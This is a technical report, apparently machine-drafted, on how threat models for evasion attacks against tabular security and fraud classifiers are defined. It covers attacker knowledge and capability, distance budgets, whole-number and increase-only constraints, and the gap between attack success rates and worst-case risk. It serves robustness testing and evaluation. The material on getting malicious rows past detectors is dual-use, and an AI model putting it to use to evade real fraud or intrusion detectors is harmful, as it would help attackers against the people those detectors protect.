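# Evasion attacks on tabular classifiers: real-valued, whole-number and increase-only changes

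## Evasion attacks on tabular classifiers and what a threat model specifies

A tabular classifier is a program that assigns a label to a row of numbers, and many security and fraud detectors take this form. A malware detector may represent a PDF file by how many times each structural keyword on a list occurs in it. A network detector represents a flow, the packets that two machines exchange in one connection, by its duration and by counts and sizes of packets. A row for a card payment might hold the amount, a code for the device and the age of the account. Each column is a feature, and the whole row is the feature vector, written x. The classifier computes a score g(x) from the vector and labels the row malicious if the score reaches a threshold and legitimate otherwise. The operator chooses the threshold to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

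An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label, without changing the classifier itself. Usually the attacker starts with a malicious item, such as a PDF that carries an exploit, and alters it until the classifier's score for it drops below the threshold. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace demonstrations against simple spam filters to 2004 and effective gradient-based attacks to 2013.

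In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, alters or relabels training rows so that the classifier learns a rule that suits the attacker. The NIST taxonomy separates poisoning from evasion by stage, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. That division is less clear for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which receive a set of labelled example rows together with the row to classify. An attacker can corrupt those examples long after the model's own training has ended. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tried both kinds of attack on the same tables of network flows. When they put 10 poisoned rows among 2,000 examples, TabPFN-2.5 labelled as benign about 96% of the malicious flows that carried the attacker's trigger pattern. Their evasion attacker could change only the row to be classified. The two attacks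 are therefore easier to distinguish by what the attacker changes than by when, since poisoning alters the data from which the classifier takes its rule and evasion alters the item to be classified.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Calling a classifier "robust to evasion" means little without specifying which attacker it withstands. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. These three categories come from a line of work that includes *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which applied them to PDF malware. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, still sorts attacks by them.

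The attacker wants a malicious row to pass as legitimate. Biggio and colleagues point out that a row which only just crosses the threshold is a poor result for the attacker, because the operator can catch it again by moving the threshold slightly. They therefore model an attacker who pushes the score g as low as possible. The attacker looks for an altered vector x′ that minimises g(x′), subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max, where d measures the distance from the original vector x and d_max is the budget, the largest change allowed. With more than two classes, the goal must also specify whether any wrong label will do or only a particular one.

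Attackers differ in how much they know about the target classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its learned parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be scores or only labels. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the features and the type of model but not the parameters. An attacker who doesn't know the target's parameters can train a surrogate model to imitate it. In the limited-knowledge scenario of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker collects data similar to the training data, submits it to the target, trains a surrogate on the labels it returns and then attacks the surrogate. Inputs that evade the surrogate often evade the target too.

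Whether an evading vector exists depends on the classifier and on the attacker's capability, which covers what the attacker may change, in which direction, in what steps and by how much. The attacker's knowledge affects only how easily they find such a vector. Biggio and colleagues observed that most earlier work let the attacker change every feature arbitrarily and limited only the number or total cost of the changes, while many real domains restrict changes further. Their formulation allows extra constraints on individual features, such as a box constraint, which keeps a feature within a fixed range, or x ≤ x′, which suits a feature that the attacker can raise but never lower. They used the second constraint for PDF keywords.

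Official taxonomies are less detailed on this point. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of testing data, control of source code, query access, and a limit on control over labels. Evasion falls under control of testing data, which does not distinguish an attacker who can set a packet count to 3.7 from one who can only add whole packets. In their survey of data types, they note that attacks in cybersecurity must respect the constraints of the application, but they do not use those constraints to define levels of capability. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to this taxonomy on 9 November, open for comment until 18 December. The draft still classifies attacks by capabilities, along with goals, objectives and knowledge, and focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions.

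The word "capability" also has no settled meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues use "capabilities" for the attacker's search methods, such as following gradients, and put limits on individual features under "feasibility". Two papers can therefore report the same capability but describe quite different attackers.

### Measuring the size of a change

An attack budget must specify how the size of a change is measured. Suppose a PDF detector counts three keywords, /OpenAction, /Comment and /PageLayout, and a malicious file has the counts (1, 0, 2). The attacker adds four comments and three page-layout entries, which gives (1, 4, 5). The change is (0, 4, 3), and there are four common ways to measure its size.

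| Measure | How to compute it | Value for (0, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features that changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0 + 4 + 3 = 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(0 + 16 + 9) = 5 |
| L-infinity | largest single absolute change | 4 |

The same budget allows different amounts of change under different measures. Under L1, a budget of 4 allows four added keywords in total. Under L-infinity, every count can change by up to 4, which allows twelve added keywords in the PDF example and 400 in a table with a hundred columns. L1 is the natural choice for the PDF example because it equals the number of keywords the attacker has to insert.

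All four measures treat increases and decreases alike, so removing four comments counts the same as adding four, although removal may break the file. They also don't restrict changes to whole numbers. Adding 3.7 comments is a smaller change than adding 4 under L1, L2 and L-infinity, but no file contains 3.7 comments. A budget alone therefore describes only part of the attacker's capability.

Scale is a further difficulty because a flow's duration in microseconds and its number of reset packets differ by many orders of magnitude. Testers therefore usually standardise each column first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Nassiri and colleagues did this and gave their attacker L-infinity budgets between 0.05 and 0.50. A budget of 0.1 permits a change of up to four packets in a column whose standard deviation is 40 packets, but only a twentieth of a packet where the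 standard deviation is half a packet. They treated all the features they kept as changeable and enforced no protocol rules, so they describe their result as a weakness of the model in feature space and do not claim that each altered row corresponds to traffic someone could send.

### How attacks search

Gradient-based attacks compute the gradient of the score g, which measures how fast g rises or falls as each feature changes, and move the vector a short way in a direction that lowers g. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many and moves the vector back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the budget.

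Detectors for tabular data are often built from decision trees, on which this procedure fails. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed cut-off (for example, is the /Comment count above 3?), follows the matching branch, and ends at a leaf that holds a score. Every vector that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the score jumps at the cut-offs.

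A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost is a widely used implementation. The ensemble's score is also made of flat pieces, but it has many more of them. To attack XGBoost with gradients, Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network to reproduce its output probabilities, ran a version of PGD on the network for 50 steps, and then tested the altered rows on XGBoost itself. Other attackers query the detector repeatedly or search through the trees' cut-offs directly.

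### Attack success rate and worst-case risk

The allowed set, A(x), contains every vector that a given attacker can reach from x. The worst-case risk of a classifier is the share of inputs x for which it misclassifies at least one vector in A(x). This risk depends on the classifier, the data and the attacker's capability, but not on a search algorithm. The attack success rate is the share of inputs for which a particular algorithm found a misclassified vector in A(x).

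The success rate is at most the worst-case risk for the same allowed set. Each success finds a misclassified member of A(x), which proves that the input counts toward the worst-case risk, but a failure does not prove that no such member exists. If an attack evades the detector with 30 of 100 malicious rows, the worst-case risk is at least 30%. Some of the other 70 rows may have no evading vector in the allowed set, while others may have one that the algorithm missed, and the success rate does not distinguish between them. An upper bound requires a proof that no member of the allowed set evades.

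The gap matters in practice. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues tested on PDFs at first seemed much harder to evade than their other classifiers, because the score was so flat that the gradient search stopped after a few steps. A modified search, which also pulled the vector towards known legitimate files, evaded the same networks far more often. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including 13 broken in a single study.

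The two figures can be compared only if two conditions hold. The first concerns the denominator. Suppose the detector misses 5 of 100 malicious rows before any attack, and the attack then evades it with 30 of the other 95. The success rate is 32% when counted over the 95 rows that the detector originally caught, while 35% of all 100 malicious rows pass. Nassiri and colleagues count only the rows originally caught. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that robust accuracy, the share of altered inputs that the classifier still labels correctly, equals one minus the success rate only under that convention.

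The second condition is that the attack must stay inside the allowed set. If an algorithm produces vectors that the real attacker cannot reach, its success rate can exceed the worst-case risk from that attacker. A published success rate can therefore be too low because the search was weak, or too high because the search allowed changes the attacker cannot make.

### Why the image convention fails for tables

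Much of the theory of evasion was developed for images. The usual definition there counts any change r as an attack if it alters the label and its size stays below a small number ε under one of the measures above. The reason for the limit is that people cannot see such a small change. Pixels all share one unit and one range, so a slight shift in their values leaves a valid picture of the same thing. Even for images, these measures only approximate how visible a change is. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) notes that two rotated copies of one picture can be far apart by these measures.

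The justification mostly disappears for tabular data. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives the example of a fraud detector with two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. A fraudster starts with a $200 transaction from an Android phone. There is no good way to say whether changing the amount to $201, or the device to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and the fraudster has little reason to care. A $2,000 payment that gets past the detector still harms the bank, even though it is visibly different from $200. The paper proposes limiting the attacker by the money or effort a change requires instead of by its numerical distance.

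The columns in the example differ in units and type. A dollar and a change of device have no common scale, and a category has no small changes. Attacks borrowed from image research handle this badly. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran HopSkipJumpAttack, a black-box method that uses only the predicted labels, without constraints and found values as high as 247,739 in a column of category codes. Other attacks change categories too little. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) tested four standard attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on three tables with both numerical and categorical columns. The attacks changed mainly the numerical columns and made few or no changes to categories. Such a test would mostly miss a switch to a borrowed phone, which may be the fraudster's easiest move.

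An attacker may also be unable to change some columns. A fraudster picks the amount and the device, but the age of the account is in the bank's records, and the fraudster can't change it however large the budget is. A feature that the attacker can change at all is called mutable. Some columns depend on others. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of total debt, which must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt, so a tiny change to only one of the three makes the record inconsistent. They also point out that switching "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one feature, the smallest possible change under L0, but describes an applicant with a different risk.

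Imperceptibility still matters to some extent where people or filters inspect the records. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) keeps an L2 limit because, in work with a major bank that it cites, manual checks by staff could stop an attack that the model had missed. It acknowledges, however, that nobody had compared the proposed definitions of imperceptibility with human judgements. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) instead uses a statistical standard, under which an altered row should not stand out from the rest of the data as an anomaly. A threat model can include either requirement as a further limit on the attacker, but neither determines which columns the attacker controls or whether a count can decrease.

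## The three attacker levels as sets of allowed changes

The three attackers have the same budget but differ in the changes they may make. A real-valued attacker may set every feature to any real number within the budget. An integer attacker must also keep count features, such as the number of packets or keywords, as whole numbers. An increase-only attacker must keep counts whole and never lower any feature.

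Let x be the starting row, x_j its j-th feature and C the set of count features. The starting row describes a real item, so its counts are already whole. With a distance d and a budget d_max, the three allowed sets are:

- A_real(x) = { x′ ∈ ℝⁿ : d(x′, x) ≤ d_max }
- A_int(x) = { x′ ∈ A_real(x) : x′_j is a whole number for every j in C }
- A_inc(x) = { x′ ∈ A_int(x) : x′_j ≥ x_j for every j }

Here ℝⁿ is the set of all rows of n real numbers. The set A_real corresponds to what *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls an unconstrained feature-space attack, in which the attacker can change every feature as long as the result stays close enough to the original. If the attacker cannot change feature j, all three sets include the condition x′_j = x_j.

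These three levels are a convenient way to order restrictions from the literature. They are not a standard scale, and many papers combine the restrictions differently.

### Why the worst-case risk cannot rise as the set shrinks

Each definition adds a condition to the one above it, so A_inc(x) ⊆ A_int(x) ⊆ A_real(x). Any evading row available to one attacker is therefore also available to every less restricted attacker. Every input that counts toward the first attacker's worst-case risk R also counts toward the less restricted attacker's risk, so R_inc ≤ R_int ≤ R_real.

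The evasion cost is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err. Each added restriction leaves this cost unchanged or raises it, because the minimum over a subset is never below the minimum over the full set.

The argument also covers losses that weigh some errors more heavily than others. In *Treant*, a method for training decision trees to withstand evasion, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues define the loss under attack as the largest total loss the attacker can cause by replacing each row x with a member of A(x). Giving the attacker fewer options cannot raise that maximum.

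The inequalities need not be strict, since a restriction may remove only rows that the attacker had no use for. They hold only when the classifier, inputs, distance and budget are the same for every attacker, so the proof does not compare classifiers trained separately against each one. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) shows that trees trained on the same points can divide them into very different regions depending on the attacker assumed in training. The proof also does not extend to attack success rates, because an algorithm may search a small set thoroughly and a large one badly, and so report more successes for the weaker attacker.

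### Whole numbers and direction are independent

The increase-only level requires whole-number changes and also forbids decreases. These two rules are independent, so applying both, either one alone, or neither gives four cases.

| | Features can rise or fall | Features can only rise |
|---|---|---|
| Any real number | real-valued | real-valued, increase-only |
| Counts stay whole | integer | integer, increase-only |

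Recent studies allow different sets of changes. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) lets chosen features of a network flow increase or decrease and acknowledges that packet counts may stop being whole numbers. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) also allows changes in both directions but rounds whole-number features.

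In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the attacker can increase features but not decrease them, because making a file larger or adding calls to system functions is easy, while removing things may break the file. The attack works on features scaled from 0 to 1 and clips values outside that range, which places it in the real-valued, increase-only cell. On BODMAS, one of its datasets, the study treats only 17 of 2,381 features as safe to modify. Limiting which features can change there rules out far more possible changes than limiting their direction does.

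The integer attacker and the real-valued, increase-only attacker cannot be ranked in general, because neither set of allowed changes contains the other. The integer attacker can remove one keyword, while the increase-only attacker can add half a keyword.

### A worked example

An example detector has two count features, a and b, and flags a row when its score, a − 0.4b − 1.5, exceeds 0. A malicious row starts at a = 3 and b = 2, so its score is 3 − 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.7. The attacker must lower the score to 0 or below. L1, the sum of the absolute changes to a and b, measures how much the attacker changes the row.

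Lowering a by one unit reduces the score by 1, while raising b by one unit reduces it by only 0.4. The real-valued attacker therefore lowers a by 0.7, which brings the score to exactly 0. No smaller change works, because each unit of L1 change reduces the score by at most 1. The integer attacker has to lower a by a whole unit, which brings the score to −0.3 with an L1 change of 1.

An attacker who cannot lower a has to raise b. With real values, the increase must be 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. With whole numbers, adding 1 to b only lowers the score to 0.3, so the row is still flagged and the attacker has to add 2.

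With a budget of 1, the real-valued and integer attackers succeed and both increase-only attackers fail. For this row, the ban on decreases therefore hinders the attacker more than the whole-number requirement does. For a second malicious row, at a = 3 and b = 3 with a score of 0.3, the whole-number requirement hinders the attacker more.

| Attacker | Cost from (3, 2) | Cost from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
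| Real-valued | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Integer | 1 | 1 |
| Real-valued, increase-only | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Integer, increase-only | 2 | 1 |

From (3, 3), the integer attacker needs a budget of 1 and the real-valued, increase-only attacker needs 0.75. If these two rows were the whole test set and the budget were 0.8, the worst-case risk would be 100% against the real-valued attacker, 50% against the real-valued, increase-only attacker and 0% against the two attackers who must keep counts whole. With a budget of 2, it would be 100% against all four. How much a restriction appears to protect the detector therefore depends on the budget and on how close the rows are to the threshold.

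Raising b helps the attacker only because b has a negative weight. An increase-only attacker cannot lower the score of a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises.

### Limits and rules for single features

The three levels treat all features alike, but a real attacker may be able to raise one column, lower another and leave a third alone. Vos and Verwer's training algorithm, GROOT, takes a separate specification of the allowed changes for each feature. Each symbol in a specification is shorthand for two numbers, the largest allowed decrease and the largest allowed increase.

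| Symbol | Meaning | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| empty | the feature is fixed | (0, 0) |
| > | it can rise by any amount | (0, ∞) |
| < | it can fall by any amount | (∞, 0) |
| <> | it can take any value | (∞, ∞) |
| ε | it can move by ε either way | (ε, ε) |

A user can also enter a pair directly, such as (1, 5). If every feature has the same ε, the specification is an ordinary L-infinity budget. In the worked example, marking a as fixed and b with ">" would let the attacker evade from any starting row, since a large enough b always brings the score below 0. The notation has no symbol for whole numbers and no way to set a budget shared across features.

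GROOT's specification also states which class's rows can move, a detail that distance-based models usually omit. Vos and Verwer note that a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail, while an ordinary sender has no reason to make a message look like spam. GROOT's users can therefore let only the malicious rows move. Another parameter, ρ, sets the fraction of malicious rows that move, for cases in which only some malware writers will try to evade the detector.

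An absolute ban on decreases may be too crude where a decrease is possible but costly. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) have an expert rate the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Lower-cost changes get larger permitted intervals. The allowed changes form a box, with an interval [x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j] for each feature, and setting every l_j to 0 gives the increase-only restriction. For a spammer, registering a new domain name costs less than renting a new server, so a count of domain names gets more room to rise than a count of IP addresses. Some features are easier to lower than to raise, as when an attacker can strip a digital signature from malware more easily than obtain one from Microsoft.

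A small example in that paper shows how assuming the wrong set of allowed changes affects a test. A split trained against a symmetric box classifies three of four points correctly when the attacker is limited to that box. If the attacker can instead raise one feature more easily than lower it, the same split classifies only two points correctly, while a split trained on the asymmetric limits classifies all four correctly.

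*Treant* describes the attacker by a set of rewriting rules and a budget K. Each rule specifies a feature, the range of current values in which the rule applies, the interval of amounts the attacker may add (which can be negative) and a cost. The attacker can apply rules in any order and any number of times, as long as their total cost stays within K. The allowed set contains every row reachable this way, including the starting row.

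Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, give an example in which the attacker starts from the row (6, 8) with a budget of 10. One rule lowers feature 1 by up to 1 at a cost of 5, if its value is between 0 and 10. Another raises feature 2 by up to 1 at a cost of 4, if its value is between 5 and 10. Applying the first rule once gives (5, 8). The tree in the example tests whether feature 1 is at most 5, so the row's label changes, and 5 units of the budget remain.

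Rules of this kind work well for counts. If each count feature has one rule that adds exactly 1 and uses 1 unit of the budget, the reachable rows are exactly those of an integer, increase-only attacker with an L1 budget of K. Adding a second rule for each feature that subtracts exactly 1 gives the integer attacker. For real-valued changes under L1, the rules of Calzavara and colleagues can only approximate the reachable set, but the approximation can be made as close as desired by using smaller steps. The rules can't directly express an L-infinity limit, because the attacker can use the whole shared budget on one feature.

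Chen and colleagues argue that their intervals are as expressive as these rules and can represent attackers with L1 limits. This claim is too strong for the box, which limits each feature separately, as an L-infinity budget does, and so cannot limit the total number of added keywords.

### Who controls a network feature

Two machines produce the numbers in a network flow, and the attacker usually controls only one of them, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with PDF keywords. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026), a paper on guaranteed robustness, sorts features into three classes. The attacker can set directly controllable features precisely, such as the size of the packets they send. Indirectly controllable features, such as rates and timing statistics, respond to sustained changes in the attacker's behaviour. Uncontrollable features,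 such as the number of bytes in the server's reply, depend on the remote machine or the network.

In the companion paper on attacks, Li counts these classes in five datasets.

| Dataset | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

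The attacks change only the directly controllable features. Keeping the indirectly controllable ones fixed makes the attacker weaker than the definition implies, since a patient attacker can influence them.

Similar features can fall into different classes in different datasets. In HIKARI-2021 and RT-IoT2022, the delay between the attacker's packets is directly controllable because the attacker schedules them. CIC-IDS-2018 records delays over the whole flow, including the server's packets, so these delays are only indirectly controllable.

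Researchers also disagree about which features an attacker can control. Li counts TCP flags, the bits in a packet header that open, acknowledge and close a connection, as directly controllable. Zaro leaves them unchanged, on the principle that attackers control what their machine sends and when, but not how the protocol software frames the exchange. But Zaro's 42 mutable features include rates and timing statistics for the whole flow, which Li would freeze. Zaro acknowledges that some of these depend partly on the victim's responses. Both papers allow changes only to features the attacker controls, yet their allowed sets differ for reasons unrelated to step size or direction.

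The smoothing paper also shows how a budget and a whole-number rule interact. Its guarantee covers changes up to a certain size in features scaled to run from 0 to 1. On this scale, one step of a count is at most 0.0001, so a change of 0.05 spans at least 500 steps and the whole-number rule hardly restricts the attacker. Li reports certified sizes between 0.05 and 0.15 and calls the guarantee conservative for flags, because a flag is either 0 or 1 and changes that small cannot flip it. But the guarantee does not cover an attacker who flips a flag directly, since that changes it by a full unit.

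### Validity and capability

A restriction on x′ can express validity or capability. A row is valid if it could exist at all, and it is within an attacker's capability if that attacker could produce it from a particular starting row. No network flow contains 3.7 packets, so a row with that count is invalid whoever submits it. A payment from a twelve-year-old account is valid because the bank has such customers, but a fraudster with a week-old account cannot produce that row.

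A tester can check validity from x′ alone but must compare x′ with x to check capability. The whole-number rule therefore concerns validity, and the direction rule concerns capability. Capability errors are harder to notice because a row that this attacker could not produce can still look normal. A data check can reject a row with 3.7 packets, but a PDF with two occurrences of a keyword is as ordinary as one with three, even if the attacker cannot go from three to two without breaking the exploit.

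Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, keep the two ideas apart. They write Ω for the conditions that every row computed from a real object satisfies, and list the mutable features separately. Later work by the same group groups the restrictions into four types:

- Mutability constraints state which features the attacker can change.
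- Boundary constraints give the lowest and highest value of each feature.
- Type constraints state whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical.
- Relation constraints connect several features.

Some relations between features are simple. In a dataset of web addresses, for example, the hostname cannot be longer than the whole address. Others are more complex. In a loan dataset, the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T through the formula I = L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1). If an attacker changes only the interest rate, the instalment no longer fits the formula. Simonetto and colleagues identified 10 relations in the loan data and 360 in a dataset of botnet traffic.

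To use such conditions in a search, they turn each one into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the condition and grows with the violation. For the rule u ≤ v, the penalty is max(0, u − v). *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) instead writes every constraint as an inequality and looks for the smallest L2 change that satisfies them all and changes the label, so its objective is an evasion cost.

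*Constrained Adaptive Attack* puts all four types into Ω. This is convenient for programming, but it mixes mutability, a fact about the attacker, with facts about which rows can exist. None of the four types covers the direction of a change. The formal language could express direction, because its formulas may refer to a feature's original value, so a tester can require the new value to be at least the original. But a tester who only fills in the four categories could record that a keyword count is mutable, non-negative and whole without recording that it cannot fall.

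Attacks often satisfy one kind of restriction without the other. Li's attack changes only the features it treats as controllable, but it does not enforce whole numbers or relations between columns, or ensure that the malicious traffic still works. Zaro rounds whole-valued features, clips values to the range in the training data and keeps each minimum, mean and maximum in order. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows still broke an arithmetic identity among the columns, such as the rule that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration.

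Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recomputing eight such identities after every step. The table gives the lowest detection rate among the repeated attacks, at budgets up to 0.2.

| Detector | Identities not enforced | Identities enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% |

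Detection by the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, fell slightly under the stricter rule, although a stricter rule should not help the attacker. This does not contradict the proof, because the figures come from searches that can miss evading rows. Recomputing a column may also move it further than the budget allowed, in which case the new set is not a subset of the old one. The difference is also small enough to be chance. Most of the altered flows in this experiment were invalid, but that did little to distort the measured robustness. The experiment covered only one set of detectors and eight identities, which is too little to show that the same holds elsewhere.

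Rows from real objects satisfy the known constraints Ω by construction, but Ω may also allow rows that no real object could produce. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which reuses the controllability classes and can recompute dependent columns, therefore calls its attack a stress test in feature space and does not claim that someone could generate every altered row by editing a recording of real packets.

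### Scenarios that grade knowledge

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) proposes ten scenarios for testing tabular models and describes them as gradually restricting the attacker's capabilities. The letters A to E indicate the attacker's access to the model and data. In A, the attacker has the model and its training data, and in B they can only query the model. In the other three, they must attack a surrogate trained on all of the target's training data (C), part of it (D), or other data from the same distribution (E). The attacker knows the domain constraints in A1 to E1 but not in A2 to E2.

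In this report's terms, these scenarios vary the attacker's knowledge but not their capability. An attacker who doesn't know about a constraint is still bound by it, because the system rejects any row that breaks it. Moving from A1 to A2 therefore makes evading rows harder to find but doesn't change the allowed set. An integer attacker and an increase-only attacker could each appear in any of the ten scenarios, so a test report should state both the scenario and the allowed set.

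### How often published attacks respect the constraints

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that 44 considered in some form whether the altered rows were feasible. The review's structural category covers data types, permitted ranges and the encoding of categories.

| Constraint | Studies that address it, of 53 |
|---|---|
| Structural | 38 (72%) |
| Mutability | 33 (62%) |
| Relations between features | 28 (53%) |
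| All three | 13 (25%) |

A study can address a constraint without enforcing it. For relations, 19 studies used explicit methods such as projection, solvers or penalties, and 13 used implicit ones, with some studies using both. The implicit methods were mostly generative models that learn what typical rows look like, and the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the rows such models generate can violate the constraints. Explicit methods need a complete list of rules, which 14 studies wrote by hand from knowledge of the field.

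These counts show that more attacks handle relations than previously thought. The review describes methods from 2019 and 2020 that adjusted dependent features together. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which shares several authors with the review, had stated in 2024 that only attacks from its own research line supported relations.

The review does not report how many studies fit each of the three attacker levels. Its structural category combines whole numbers with ranges and encodings, so at most 38 of the studies kept counts as whole numbers. Its mutability category records which features stay fixed, but does not separately count attacks that let a feature increase but not decrease.

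## Real-valued changes and how far they overstate risk

Standard gradient attacks search over real-valued changes, and many of the rows they return could not come from a real network flow or payment. Researchers often conclude that these tests overstate the risk, but that depends on what a more restricted attacker could do with the same inputs.

### How an attack makes an invalid row

Suppose a network detector uses two counts, and a malicious flow has 3 packets and 600 bytes. In the training data, packets have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 4, while bytes have a mean of 8,600 and a standard deviation of 10,000. The tester standardises both columns and gives the attacker an L-infinity budget of 0.1. For this flow, the detector's score falls when packets rise or bytes fall. One FGSM step therefore raises the packet count and lowers the byte count, each by the full budget.

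| Column | Original value | Standardised | After the step | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 3 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 11 + 4 × (−1.9) = 3.4 |
| Bytes | 600 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 8,600 + 10,000 × (−0.9) = −400 |

Both changes are small on the standardised scale, and neither looks wrong. The flow has 3.4 packets and a negative number of bytes, but this is visible only after the values are converted back to their original units.

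Real-valued changes can also produce invalid categories. Testers usually use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. A Visa payment has a 1 under Visa and a 0 under Mastercard, and a step of 0.1 can change these to 0.9 and 0.1. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, describes such a row as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

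Repairing one column at a time does not always help. Nassiri and colleagues clipped each feature to the range they observed in the attacked sample, which would remove the −400 bytes but leave the 3.4 packets. Rounding the packets to 3 and raising the bytes to 0 makes each number acceptable on its own, but no real flow has three packets and no bytes if the byte count includes packet headers. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own tests, because real packet sizes limit the ratio of bytes to packets. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) adds that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes and that some flow collectors impose a maximum duration, so a tester has to check both limits.

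Which repairs matter also depends on the attack. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes an attack that moves a malicious flow part of the way towards the average benign flow. If the malicious flow has 3 packets, the benign average is 12 and the strength is 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9 packets. The study then rounds packet and byte counts, removes negative values, keeps retransmitted bytes at or below total bytes, and leaves six categorical features unchanged. Rounding matters more here than removing negative values, because a point between two non-negative values is never negative, although the study gives negative byte counts as one reason for the repairs.

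### What a budget in standard deviations allows

In the example, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows a change of up to 0.4 packets and 1,000 bytes. An attacker limited to whole numbers cannot change the packet count at all, because adding one packet would need a budget of 0.25. The whole-number rule hardly restricts changes to the byte count, which can still move to any whole number within 1,000 of its starting value.

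Neither limit reflects how hard the change is for a real attacker. Sending one more packet may be as easy as padding an existing one, but this budget permits only the padding. The standard deviation also depends on the data, and a few very large transfers can increase it a lot. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, the same packet column needs 16-bit integers in one dataset and 32-bit integers in the other, because the second network has flows with much larger counts. A budget of 0.1 probably allows a different number of packets in each, even though both tests would have the same stated threat model.

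Kireev and colleagues replace distance with a monetary cost, which can apply to categories as well as numbers, differ between an increase and a decrease, and add up over several changed features. It can also be compared with the attacker's gain. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least τ from a payment that would bring in g can spend up to g − τ on evasion. With a required profit of $50, the limit is $150 for a $200 payment and $1,950 for a $2,000 payment, so a single budget for all rows would be wrong for at least one of them.

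The defender rarely knows these costs exactly, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough. If every change costs the real attacker at least as much as the defender assumed, a classifier that withstands the assumed attacker also withstands the real one.

### The overstatement argument

Let A_true(x) be the set of rows that the real attacker can reach from x, and A_test(x) the set that the test allows. The argument that the test overstates risk has two premises:

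- Containment: A_true(x) lies inside A_test(x) for every input x.
- No valid alternative: for at least one input, A_test(x) contains an evading row but A_true(x) does not.

If both hold, the worst-case risk is higher in the test than from the real attacker. The difference is the share of inputs that have an evading row in the tested set but none in the true set.

An attack can return many invalid rows without overstating risk, though researchers often treat such rows as evidence that it does. Suppose a real-valued attack evades a detector with 60 of 100 malicious flows, and every evading row contains a fractional number of packets. Discarding the invalid rows leaves no successes, whether or not the flows also have valid evading rows that the attack did not return. If none of the 60 flows has one, the true risk from those flows is zero and the test badly overstated it. But if they all do,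 a real attacker can evade with all 60, and the test did not overstate the risk.

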